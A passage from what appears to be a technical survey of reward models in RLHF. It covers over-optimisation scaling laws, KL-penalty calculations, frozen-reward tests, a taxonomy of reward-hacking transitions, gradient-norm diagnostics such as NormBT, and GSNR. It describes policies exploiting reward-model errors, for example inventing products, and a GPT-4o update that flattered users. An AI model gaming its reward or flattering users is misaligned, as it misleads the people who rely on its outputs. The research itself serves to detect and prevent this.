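Some of the apparent errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, and people inspected a random 20% of the questions. If a prompt fits two of the four answers equally well, a reward model can be marked wrong for a reasonable choice. This makes the gap between a model's score and 100% hard to interpret, but it should affect comparisons between models less, since all of them were tested on the same prompts.

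## Errors that appear when a policy is optimised against the reward

Translation, paraphrase and the other shifts described so far change the test data without regard to where the reward model is wrong. Fine-tuning a policy against the reward model raises the probability of high-scoring responses, including responses that the reward model overrates. It therefore acts as a search for these overrated responses and can find mistakes too rare to show up in an ordinary test set.

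Suppose that the starting policy writes a certain bad response with probability 0.0001. The reward model overrates this response by 10 points and scores everything else correctly, so its average error is only 0.001. A test set of 10,000 pairs from this policy would contain the bad response about twice, and held-out accuracy would look excellent. Now suppose that the bad response scores 10 and all the others score 0. By the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy, the bad response's new probability is

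0.0001 · e^(10/β) / (0.0001 · e^(10/β) + 0.9999)

At a penalty weight of β = 2, this is about 1.5%. At β = 1, it is about 69%, so halving the penalty turns a rare blemish into the policy's usual answer. (With these numbers the bad response is truly worth 0, no worse than the rest. If it is truly worth −1 and the reward model still overrates it by 10, it scores 9 and takes 45% of the probability at β = 1. The average true reward then falls by about 0.45, some 450 times the average error.)

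Best-of-n selection finds the same bad response more slowly. It picks that response whenever it is among the n candidates, which happens 0.16% of the time at n = 16, 9.5% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000.

### Low training error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a reward model can have a low average error on the data and still make a bad policy optimal. The paper measures error as the average gap between learned and true reward over the data, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Suppose the state-action pairs that a policy might visit make up less than a fraction ε of the data. Then, however high that policy's regret, some reward model has an average error below ε and makes the policy optimal.

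The proof uses a reward model that matches the true reward everywhere except on the responses the bad policy writes, which all get the highest possible score. The error on those responses is at most the full range of the reward, and they make up less than ε of the data. The average error therefore stays below ε, even though no policy can outscore the bad one.

This worst-case result shows that such a reward model exists, but leaves open whether training would ever produce it. Fluri and colleagues also prove that if the data give every possible response some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. However, the error may need to be extremely small. If the rarest response has probability p in the data, an average error of ε still allows an error of ε/p on that response. There are about 10^235 possible sequences of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so p is at most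 about 10^-235 for responses of that length, and the guarantee has little practical use for language models.

A reward model with a small average error can still produce a bad policy, even with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, if the reference policy makes some bad response rare enough. With a penalty of weight β, a response that has probability p under the reference policy takes over half the optimised policy once its score is about β log(1/p) above the rest. If the reward model overrates only that response, and by that amount, its average error is about p β log(1/p), which goes to zero as p does. At β = 1, a one-in-10,000 response needs an advantage of 9.2 points and a one-in-a-million response needs 13.8, but the average error falls from 0.0009 to 0.000014.

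Bounding the scores helps somewhat. If all scores lie within a band of width B, the optimal policy cannot multiply any response's probability by more than e^(B/β), so a sufficiently rare response stays rare, though many similar rare responses could together become common. Better data coverage also helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that, for linear rewards, a policy trained on the ordinary reward estimate can fail, while one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the right responses.

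### How true reward rises and falls

Using an earlier version of their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with labellers' preferences. One of the policies had reached a KL divergence of 250, whereas choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a divergence of about 10.

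Their later reward models did well on targeted tests. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the improvement also made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. A bias towards length reduces accuracy only slightly on the average pair, but a policy can easily exploit it by writing longer summaries.

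#### The gold reward model experiments

Mapping the rise and fall in detail would take far more human comparisons than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward model, and treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured the gold score along the way. (Whether a gold model is a fair substitute for human judgement is a question about testing diagnostics, and comes up there.)

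Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R(d) the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted their results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b take different values for the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first and b how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

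| Method | Distance d at the peak | Gold gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a / (2b) | a² / (4b) |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(a/b − 1) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Under the formula, the score falls back to its starting level at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion candidates, so best-of-n is unlikely to lose all of its gains in practice.

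The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from small distances d to larger ones, but the team chose it after seeing the data. It cannot hold near d = 0 because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the same coefficient a fitted every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so the peak came later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies were barely better than guessing. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one hardly changed the held-out loss (0.684 instead of 0.686), whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same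 held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size, but they had only weak evidence for this.

Two other findings were less expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise sooner than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, since the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score, so its effect was like stopping early. According to the paper, the KL penalty result may depend on the training settings.

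The curves are averages, and results for a single prompt can be quite different. For a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, the response that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, which the gold model also gave a high score. The top response out of 100 was a garbled description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a negative gold score. The top response out of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

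#### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise without reversing it. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain:

share = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of every gain in proxy score is real, so more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to another mechanism, in which the policy moves away from the training data and the relation between proxy and true reward breaks down. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the training pairs, but not at five times those lengths. Gao and colleagues associate the noise with a and the breakdown with b. This is a reasonable reading of the formulas, but they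 didn't test the two mechanisms separately.

If that reading is right, retraining the reward model on fresh responses should reduce the second effect. Dividing a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b · d · log k to the final gold score. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances of the rounds sum to d. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

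*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula for over-optimisation to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit. These methods don't train an explicit reward model, so over-optimisation can occur without one.

Aouad and colleagues asked how far a given amount of preference data can support optimisation. In their theoretical model, a policy at KL divergence K, chosen with the help of M comparisons, can gain at most

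s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where s is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with. Even with p = 1, 300,000 comparisons would support a divergence of only about 13.

The experiments measured the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score achievable with each proxy grew roughly as √log M, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but under either form each doubling of the data adds little. The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so it represents most of a reward model's generalisation by a single number, p. The experiments also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed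 policy rather than training a new one.

### Training a fresh agent on a frozen reward

Training a policy alongside a reward model can hide the reward model's faults. In experiments with games and simulated robots, researchers often alternate between training the policy and updating the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour. Even if the policy ends up behaving well, the reward model may be badly wrong about behaviour the policy never tried. Researchers can test for this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch.

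*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an early result of this kind from Ibarz and colleagues' work on Atari games. Ibarz and colleagues trained a new agent against a frozen reward model from their most successful training run. As the agent trained, its score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) systematically tested reward models by training new agents on them, using a known reward in place of human judges. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, without changing the number of comparisons. When the original agent trained for longer, it performed better but the new agents performed worse. A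 developer who judged the reward models by the original agents' performance would therefore have preferred the ones that produced the worst new agents.

In the long runs, nearly all the comparisons concerned good running, and few showed the stages between flailing and running. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model therefore gave little useful guidance to a new agent, which starts by flailing. They found no significant effect of the same kind in their simpler grid environments.

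One of those environments did show another kind of failure. It has two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room, and the learned rewards for that room were sometimes too high. Some agents trained on the learned rewards did better than the originals, but almost as many pursued the false rewards and earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models, a method for handling uncertainty, removed these failures.

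In RLHF, fine-tuning starts from a supervised model whose responses resemble the training pairs, rather than from random behaviour, so the HalfCheetah failure may be milder. But false rewards outside the data are as much of a danger in RLHF as in the grid, and a developer who reuses an old reward model on a new policy is in effect running the frozen-reward test.

Passing the test once is also limited evidence, because a reward that is safe for one amount of optimisation can become unsafe with more. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new agents on rewards repaired with feedback, and they did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when the new agent trained for many more steps than the repair had used.

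### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

If the policy concentrates on a few high-scoring responses, errors on other responses should hardly matter. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalise this argument. They rank the starting policy's responses from 0 to 1 by true reward, so that the starting policy averages 0.5, and suppose that the proxy shuffles these ranks. After optimisation with penalty weight β, a response with proxy rank u has a weight proportional to e^(u/β). At β = 0.1, the top tenth of responses by proxy score receive 63% of the probability, and the bottom half receive less than 1%.

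The table uses values calculated from their formula to show how far the claim holds. It gives the policy's average true rank, which in this model is also its win rate against the starting policy.

| Proxy's ranking | β = 0.1 (KL 1.3) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Top tenth in reverse order, the rest correct | 0.890 | 0.919 |
| Top tenth correct, the rest in reverse order | 0.642 | 0.974 |

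Errors in scoring the best responses matter most once optimisation has moved the policy far enough that it writes mostly those responses. Under heavier optimisation, a proxy that scores only the best tenth of responses correctly does almost as well as a perfect one, and clearly better than a proxy that is wrong only about that tenth. Under light optimisation, the proxy that is wrong only about the best tenth does better.

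Reversing the top tenth is also a mild error. However strong the optimisation, the policy stays at the 90th percentile, because the proxy only misorders excellent and very good responses. Losses are large when the proxy ranks a poor response at the top, as in the worked example. Accuracy therefore matters among the responses with the highest proxy scores, some of which may be poor.

The model also assumes that the proxy score depends only on the true reward, so two equally good responses always score the same, which rules out a preference for length or style. A 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, which McKinney and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. Its reward model became worse at predicting people's choices between two responses as the scores of those responses rose.

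Zhang and colleagues tested their idea with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one, instead of Bradley-Terry reward models. They refined the rubrics by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished one response from another. On medical questions, a policy trained with rubrics refined on one pair of responses from a good model won 22.4% of comparisons with a stronger model. The win rate rose to 26.5% with one pair from a better model and to 34.4% with four varied, high-quality pairs. These results fit the theory, but the last figure reflects more pairs and more variety as well as better responses, and GPT-4.1 was both the source of the rubrics and the judge.

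### Telling reward hacking from other failures

A fine-tuning run can go wrong without the policy exploiting the reward. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, sorts failures by comparing a policy's responses to the same prompt at two checkpoints, which are saved copies from different points in training. The label depends on whether the proxy score and an outside judge's score went up or down. The study applied it to 1,920 such transitions, with these results:

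| Proxy score | Judge's score | Label | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 99 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 748 |
| Any other combination | | Mixed | 724 |

In one case of reward hacking, a sensible answer about tax software changed to recommend invented products called UberTax and LyftTax. The proxy score rose, while one judge's rating fell from 6 to 2 out of 10 and the other's from 7 to 4. A separate label, evaluator gaming, covers the 75 transitions in which the two judges' ratings moved in opposite directions.

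The right response depends on which label applies. In reward hacking, the score rises as the policy gets worse, so the reward model needs correcting. In optimisation collapse, the score falls along with quality, so the fault more likely lies in the training procedure. Proxy under-alignment is also a reward model error, but here the score falls when the policy improves, which discourages improvement.

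The counts are weak estimates of how common each failure is. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the study used 64 prompts with one rating per judge for each response. The first four labels also occurred about equally often, roughly as they would if the proxy and the judge moved independently. Some of the apparent reward hacking is therefore probably noise in the ratings. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, the count fell from 127 to 86.

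The study's early-warning result needs the same caution. A classifier using only measurements from before a transition separated future reward hacking from other cases fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But its strongest signal was a high earlier rating from the judge, and a low earlier proxy score also counted towards a warning. Unusually high ratings tend to fall at the next measurement and unusually low scores tend to rise, whatever the policy is doing. The test data also shared prompts and training runs with the classifier's training data.

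Averaging over prompts can hide reward hacking. In 3 of the 12 training settings, no pair of checkpoints showed reward hacking on average, although it appeared on some individual prompts.

### A failure of generalisation or of the measure

Researchers disagree about what kind of failure over-optimisation is. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting and calls it "a measurement/metric problem" rather than a generalisation problem. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but proxy reward is the wrong target.

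This describes the policy correctly, but it doesn't settle whether the reward model has generalised badly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward models clearly had. A gold reward model both labelled the training pairs and defined the true reward, so the labels were correct by construction. The gold score fell because the proxies had not learned from those labels how to score the responses that optimisation reached. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, as one would expect of a failure to generalise.

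Gao and colleagues also note that over-optimisation can come from a mismatch between the labels and what people really want, which their design leaves out. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 looks like a case of this. It made the model flatter users and agree with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days. Lambert recounts that the training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, although some expert testers felt something was off. Even a reward model that predicted those users' preferences perfectly might have produced the same behaviour.

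Fresh labels can distinguish poor generalisation from a flaw in what the labels measure. If people judge the optimised policy's responses under the original instructions and disagree with the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did, the reward model has generalised badly. If they agree with it but the responses are still bad by a more careful standard, the labels measure the wrong thing.

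Anthropic has used a less resource-intensive version of the first check, which Lambert also describes. It split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored the policy with both. A widening gap between the two scores shows that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the model it was optimised against. Errors that both models share, such as a preference for longer responses that is present throughout the data, do not produce a gap.

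Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a better reward model could in principle solve this kind of exploitation, but that whether it would in practice was one of the biggest open questions about the approach. The answer depends partly on the type of failure. Gradients, sharpness and uncertainty all describe how a reward model has fitted its labels, so at best they can indicate that it will generalise badly from those labels, but they could not have shown that a thumbs-up was the wrong thing to predict.

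## What the size of a training gradient shows

The gradient of a preference pair's loss has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how strongly the pair influences the parameter update. The norm depends on two factors, and only one of them reflects whether the model ranks the pair correctly, so a small norm does not necessarily mean that the model has learned its data well.

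### Splitting the norm

If d is again the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is −log σ(d). Its slope with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), and the chain rule gives

gradient = −(1 − σ(d)) · ∇(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two scores and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The norm is therefore

‖gradient‖ = (1 − σ(d)) · ‖∇(r⁺ − r⁻)‖

*When Distance Distracts* splits the size of the gradient for a preference pair into two factors. The first is the prediction error, which is the probability that the model gives to the wrong ranking. It is close to 0 for a pair ranked correctly by a wide margin. The second is the model's sensitivity to the pair, or how much a small change in the parameters can alter the gap between the two scores. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves the sensitivity unchanged, so it contains no information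 about which response people preferred.

At the final linear layer the sensitivity has a simple form. The score is w · h + b, where h is the representation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The gradient of a score with respect to w is just h, and b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so

‖gradient at the final layer‖ = (1 − σ(d)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

This is exact. The quantity ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ is the representation distance, and it can easily outweigh the prediction error:

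| Pair | Score difference | Prediction error | Distance | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misranked, similar representations | −1 | 0.731 | 0.2 | 0.146 |
| Correctly ranked, distant representations | +1 | 0.269 | 5 | 1.345 |

The pair that the model already ranks correctly has a norm about nine times as large. Its chosen response would have to lead by about 3.5 points before its norm fell to that of the misranked pair. (A one-point gap at a distance of 0.2 is possible only if w has a length of at least 5, since the score difference can't exceed that length times the distance.)

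The imbalance is even larger in how much a training step on a pair changes that pair's score difference. By the earlier formula for explicit reward models, a step on the final layer changes this difference by the learning rate times the prediction error times the square of the distance. For these two pairs, the changes are 0.029 and 6.72 times the learning rate, a ratio of about 230.

Most of the parameters lie below the final layer, and there the split is less exact. Their share of the gradient depends on how each representation shifts when the parameters change. The paper assumes that these shifts differ between two responses by at most a constant L times the representation distance. Under this smoothness assumption, the norm for the whole network is at most

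(1 − σ(d)) · √(1 + (L‖w‖)²) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

This is only an upper bound. The final layer's share of the gradient gives a lower bound of (1 − σ(d)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, but if L‖w‖ were 100, the upper bound would be about 100 times larger. The assumption could also fail, because two very different texts might have almost the same representation and still react differently to a change in the parameters. Such a pair would have a small distance but a large gradient.

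The distance correlated fairly well with the whole network's sensitivity in the two models the researchers checked. The correlation was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter language model from Google. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of reward-model training but rose to 0.93 after some training.

### What a small norm can mean

A small gradient norm can mean that the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. It can also mean that the representations of the two responses are close, whether or not the model ranks them correctly. *When Distance Distracts* gives two possible reasons for this. The responses may be near-duplicates of similar quality, in which case a weak update does no harm. Or the difference may be obvious to a person but barely show up in the representations, in which case the weak update keeps the model from learning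 something it needs.

One of the paper's examples of the second kind is a pair of programs meant to return the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. The programs differ by one letter. Both try each possible divisor j, but the correct one checks whether j is prime, while the faulty one checks whether n is prime and so always returns 1.

Even when a small norm comes from a wide margin, the model may have reached that margin by a shortcut. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes preference tuning of an 8-billion-parameter language model. In 88.1% of the training pairs, only one of the two responses contained a block of reasoning. Validation accuracy reached 98.5% after 14% of one pass through the data, and most later batches contributed almost no gradient. A model could separate most of those pairs by detecting the block, without judging the answer. In a larger model's data, only 1.3% of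 pairs differed in this way, and accuracy levelled off at 92.6%. These experiments tuned language models directly rather than training a separate reward model, but a wide margin shrinks the gradient in both cases.

Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward heads on fixed representations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each using 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset, and tested them on the same comparisons. The size of the learned margins alone did not explain the heads' accuracy, which also depended on how well the training comparisons connected to those in the test.

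Large norms are ambiguous too. If the model scores the better response three points higher but the labeller clicked the other one by mistake, the prediction error is 0.95, and the pair produces a large gradient in the wrong direction. The norm shown in a training log is usually that of the average gradient over a batch, which may be small because gradients from different pairs cancel out. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) addresses this problem.

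### Which pairs have small gradients

*When Distance Distracts* compares gradient norms across the four parts of RewardBench. Reasoning pairs had the smallest norms on average and the smallest distances between the two responses. The responses in chat and safety pairs were much further apart. A typical safety pair contrasts a refusal with an attempt to comply, so the two have little in common.

The researchers then grouped pairs by score difference, so that the prediction error was nearly constant within each group, and found that the gradient norm still grew with distance. This follows from the formula at the final layer, so the measurement is mainly useful for showing that real pairs vary enough in distance for the effect to matter.

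These are the gradients that benchmark pairs would produce if used for training. They show that a reward model trained on a similar mixture would learn less from each reasoning pair than from each safety pair. The researchers separately changed the gradients to test whether this lowers the model's accuracy.

### The NormBT correction

Their method, NormBT, gives each pair a weight that offsets its representation distance. The ideal weight would be one divided by the pair's sensitivity, which would leave a gradient norm equal to the prediction error. Computing that for every pair takes extra backward passes through the network, so NormBT uses the distance instead. It works in four steps:

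1. Compute the two representations, which training needs anyway, and take the distance between them.
2. Update a running average μ of the distance, keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the current batch's mean.
3. Set the pair's weight to μ / (‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Multiply the pair's Bradley-Terry loss by this weight, treating the weight as a fixed number when computing the gradient.

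The running average μ keeps the typical weight near one. Distances drift a lot as the network trains, and without μ this drift would change the size of every update.

If μ is 2, the misranked pair in the earlier example gets a weight of 10 and the correctly ranked pair a weight of 0.4. Their gradient norms at the final layer become 1.46 and 0.54, so the misranked pair now has the larger norm. A step on the correctly ranked pair, which is the more distant one, still moves its own score difference about 9 times as far as a step on the misranked pair does, down from 230 times. The gap remains because this effect depends on the square of the distance, and NormBT removes only one of the two factors of distance.

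### Results by model, dataset and category

The researchers trained gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Unified-Feedback and Skywork. The table shows how many percentage points RewardBench accuracy changed when NormBT replaced the ordinary loss.

| Base model | Training data | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
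| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | +0.56 | −0.55 | 0.00 | +5.30 | +1.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unified-Feedback | +1.40 | −0.11 | +2.50 | +5.23 | +2.26 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | +2.52 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +3.25 | +1.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | −2.23 | +0.44 | −1.08 | +7.55 | +1.17 |

(The paper prints a baseline average of 75.24% for Llama on Unified-Feedback. Its four categories average 74.70%, which is the figure behind the 2.26 here.)

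Accuracy on reasoning improved in all four settings, as the analysis predicted, while accuracy on harder chat hardly changed. Gemma's safety accuracy didn't change on either dataset, and Llama lost accuracy on both chat and safety when trained on Skywork. On harder chat, gemma trained on Unified-Feedback was right only 40% of the time with either loss. Accuracy that far below chance suggests that the model relies on a cue that favours the worse response, and rebalancing the same pairs did not correct this.

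Repeating the experiment with five random seeds and half the data gives a rough estimate of the noise. Reasoning improved by 5.16 points with a standard error of 2.13, while safety changed by −0.16 with a standard error of 0.49. The reasoning gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and changes of half a point in the table mean little.

Among the RewardBench pairs that only one of the two models ranked correctly, NormBT's advantage was largest at small distances, which is good evidence that the method works for the stated reason. But other changes to training achieved part of the gain without using distance. For gemma on Unified-Feedback, NormBT raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 80.7%. Clipping, a standard technique that limits the size of each batch's gradient, raised it to 78.0%, and weighting pairs by the gap between their human ratings raised it to 78.1%. A stricter test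 of the explanation would shuffle the NormBT weights among the pairs.

The details of the weighting also matter. Without the running average, reasoning accuracy dropped to 65.0%, well below the accuracy with the ordinary loss. Replacing the distance with cosine similarity, or with a distance between representations averaged over all tokens, also gave a lower overall average than the ordinary loss. All the models were small, and the researchers trained them by stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update to each parameter, might change how much the weighting helps.

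#### Other benchmarks and best-of-n

On three further benchmarks, a NormBT model was more accurate on average than its counterpart, by 4.1 points on RewardBench 2, 1.1 on RM-Bench and only 0.5 on Preference Proxy Evaluations. Accuracy barely changed on RM-Bench's code questions (50.19% before and 50.05% after) or on the programming part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (56.07% before and 56.09% after). These results fit poorly with the explanation, since near-identical programs are its main example. Some of the gain on RewardBench may be specific to that benchmark because, as Wu and colleagues found, its correct and incorrect maths solutions also differ in format.

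The researchers also used the gemma models for best-of-n selection on 1,000 prompts, with up to 402 candidates each. Responses chosen with NormBT had higher gold scores. But the gold reward model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, so it may share biases with the models it was used to evaluate. The researchers did not fine-tune a policy with reinforcement learning, so there is no evidence yet on how well the correction works under that kind of optimisation.

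In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) test a related method, which adds a penalty that pushes the scores in each batch to sum to zero. They identify a wide spread in the norms of the representations as the main source of over-optimisation. When they fine-tuned a policy against the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward models, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions, rose by 7% and its responses became 40% shorter. In the NormBT researchers' comparison, the same penalty left average accuracy on RewardBench unchanged. These results are compatible because a penalty on extreme scores could matter mainly once training pushes a policy towards them.

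### Whether gradient norms predict generalisation

The NormBT experiments support the claim that representation distance biases what a reward model learns. They do not test whether a developer can use gradient norms to predict which of several reward models will generalise best. That would require measuring gradient norms and later performance for many reward models, but the paper compares training losses instead.

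Raw gradient norms may also be unable to show which reward models generalise better, because they depend on the scale of each model's representations. If all of a reward model's representations are multiplied by ten and the final layer's weights are divided by ten, every score stays the same, so the model generalises exactly as before, but its gradient norms at the final layer are ten times as large. This scale differs between language models and drifts even within one training run. A comparison across models would need to correct for it, perhaps by dividing by the average distance, as NormBT does.

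In image classification, the gradient norm at the last layer can predict accuracy very well. In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) measured this norm for trained classifiers on many test sets without using the sets' labels. They used the classifier's prediction as the label when its confidence exceeded 0.5, and a random label otherwise. Accuracy was lower on test sets with larger norms. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the norm accounted for over 99% of the variance in accuracy across corrupted versions of the test images. On Office-31, which has natural shifts between sources of images, it accounted for about 61%.

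Xie and colleagues bound the gradient norm by the error on each image times the size of its representation. Each correlation they report is for one fixed network on many test sets, so the network's overall scale cannot distort the comparison. A developer choosing between reward models compares many networks for one intended use, so differences in scale could distort that comparison.

Copying the method would also raise a problem with labels. If a reward model's own ranking serves as the label, the prediction error becomes 1 − σ(|d|), which is small whenever the model is confident, including when it is confidently wrong. On lightly garbled responses, LeVine and colleagues found exactly this kind of overconfidence. (In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a gradient norm does track the reward model's accuracy during fine-tuning,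 but it is the norm of the policy's objective, a different quantity that belongs with sharpness.)

A pair's gradient norm also doesn't show the gradient's direction. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, measure a pair's effect more directly. They sample many parameter settings close to those of a trained reward model and measure how the pair's loss, relative to the average training loss, varies with the loss on RM-Bench. If the two rise and fall together, giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. If they move in opposite directions, more weight should raise it, regardless of the size of the pair's gradient.

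They used these estimates to reweight the Skywork pairs and retrained a 9-billion-parameter model, aiming to raise accuracy on the RM-Bench pairs where style favours the wrong answer and lower it on those where style favours the right one. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the first kind and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the second. Weights computed on this model also reduced the bias in models of 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, so the weights seem to reflect properties of the pairs themselves.

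The method needs a labelled benchmark to set the weights, and RM-Bench served both for this and for measuring the gain. RewardBench 2 is a fairer test of generalisation because it was not used to set the weights, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. A more detailed set of weights, with separate targets for subjects such as chat and code, raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered it on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

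## Agreement between training gradients

The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) measures how far the gradients of different preference pairs agree instead of cancelling out. For one parameter of the model, it is

r = (mean of the per-example gradients)² / (variance of the per-example gradients)

Suppose four pairs have gradients of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 for some parameter. The mean is 1 and the variance is 0.02, so r is 50. If the gradients are −3, −2, 4 and 5 instead, the mean is still 1, but the variance is 12.5 and r is 0.08. A training step moves the parameter equally far in both cases, and a log of average gradients would look the same. But in the second case, the step raises the loss on two of the four pairs.

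GSNR also avoids one problem with gradient norms, which is that they depend on scale. If every gradient for a parameter grows tenfold, the squared mean and the variance both grow a hundredfold, so their ratio r stays the same.

### The one-step generalisation ratio

*Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) connects GSNR to generalisation by analysing a single step of gradient descent. It uses the ratio of the expected drop in test loss to the expected drop in training loss. A ratio of 1 means that all of the improvement carries over to the test data, and a ratio of 0 means that none of it does.

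For one parameter, the derivation is short. Let g be the mean gradient over all the data that the source could produce and ρ² the variance between examples. The average gradient over n training examples is g + ε, where ε is sampling noise with variance ρ²/n. With a small learning rate λ, the step lowers the training loss by about λ(g + ε)², which averages λ(g² + ρ²/n). The test set has its own noise ε′, so the step lowers the test loss by about λ(g + ε)(g + ε′). The two noises are independent, so this averages λg². Dividing one by the other gives

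ratio = g² / (g² + ρ²/n) = r / (r + 1/n)

The term ρ²/n is the part of the training improvement that comes from fitting the accidents of the sample. Whether a given GSNR is high or low therefore depends on how it compares with 1/n:

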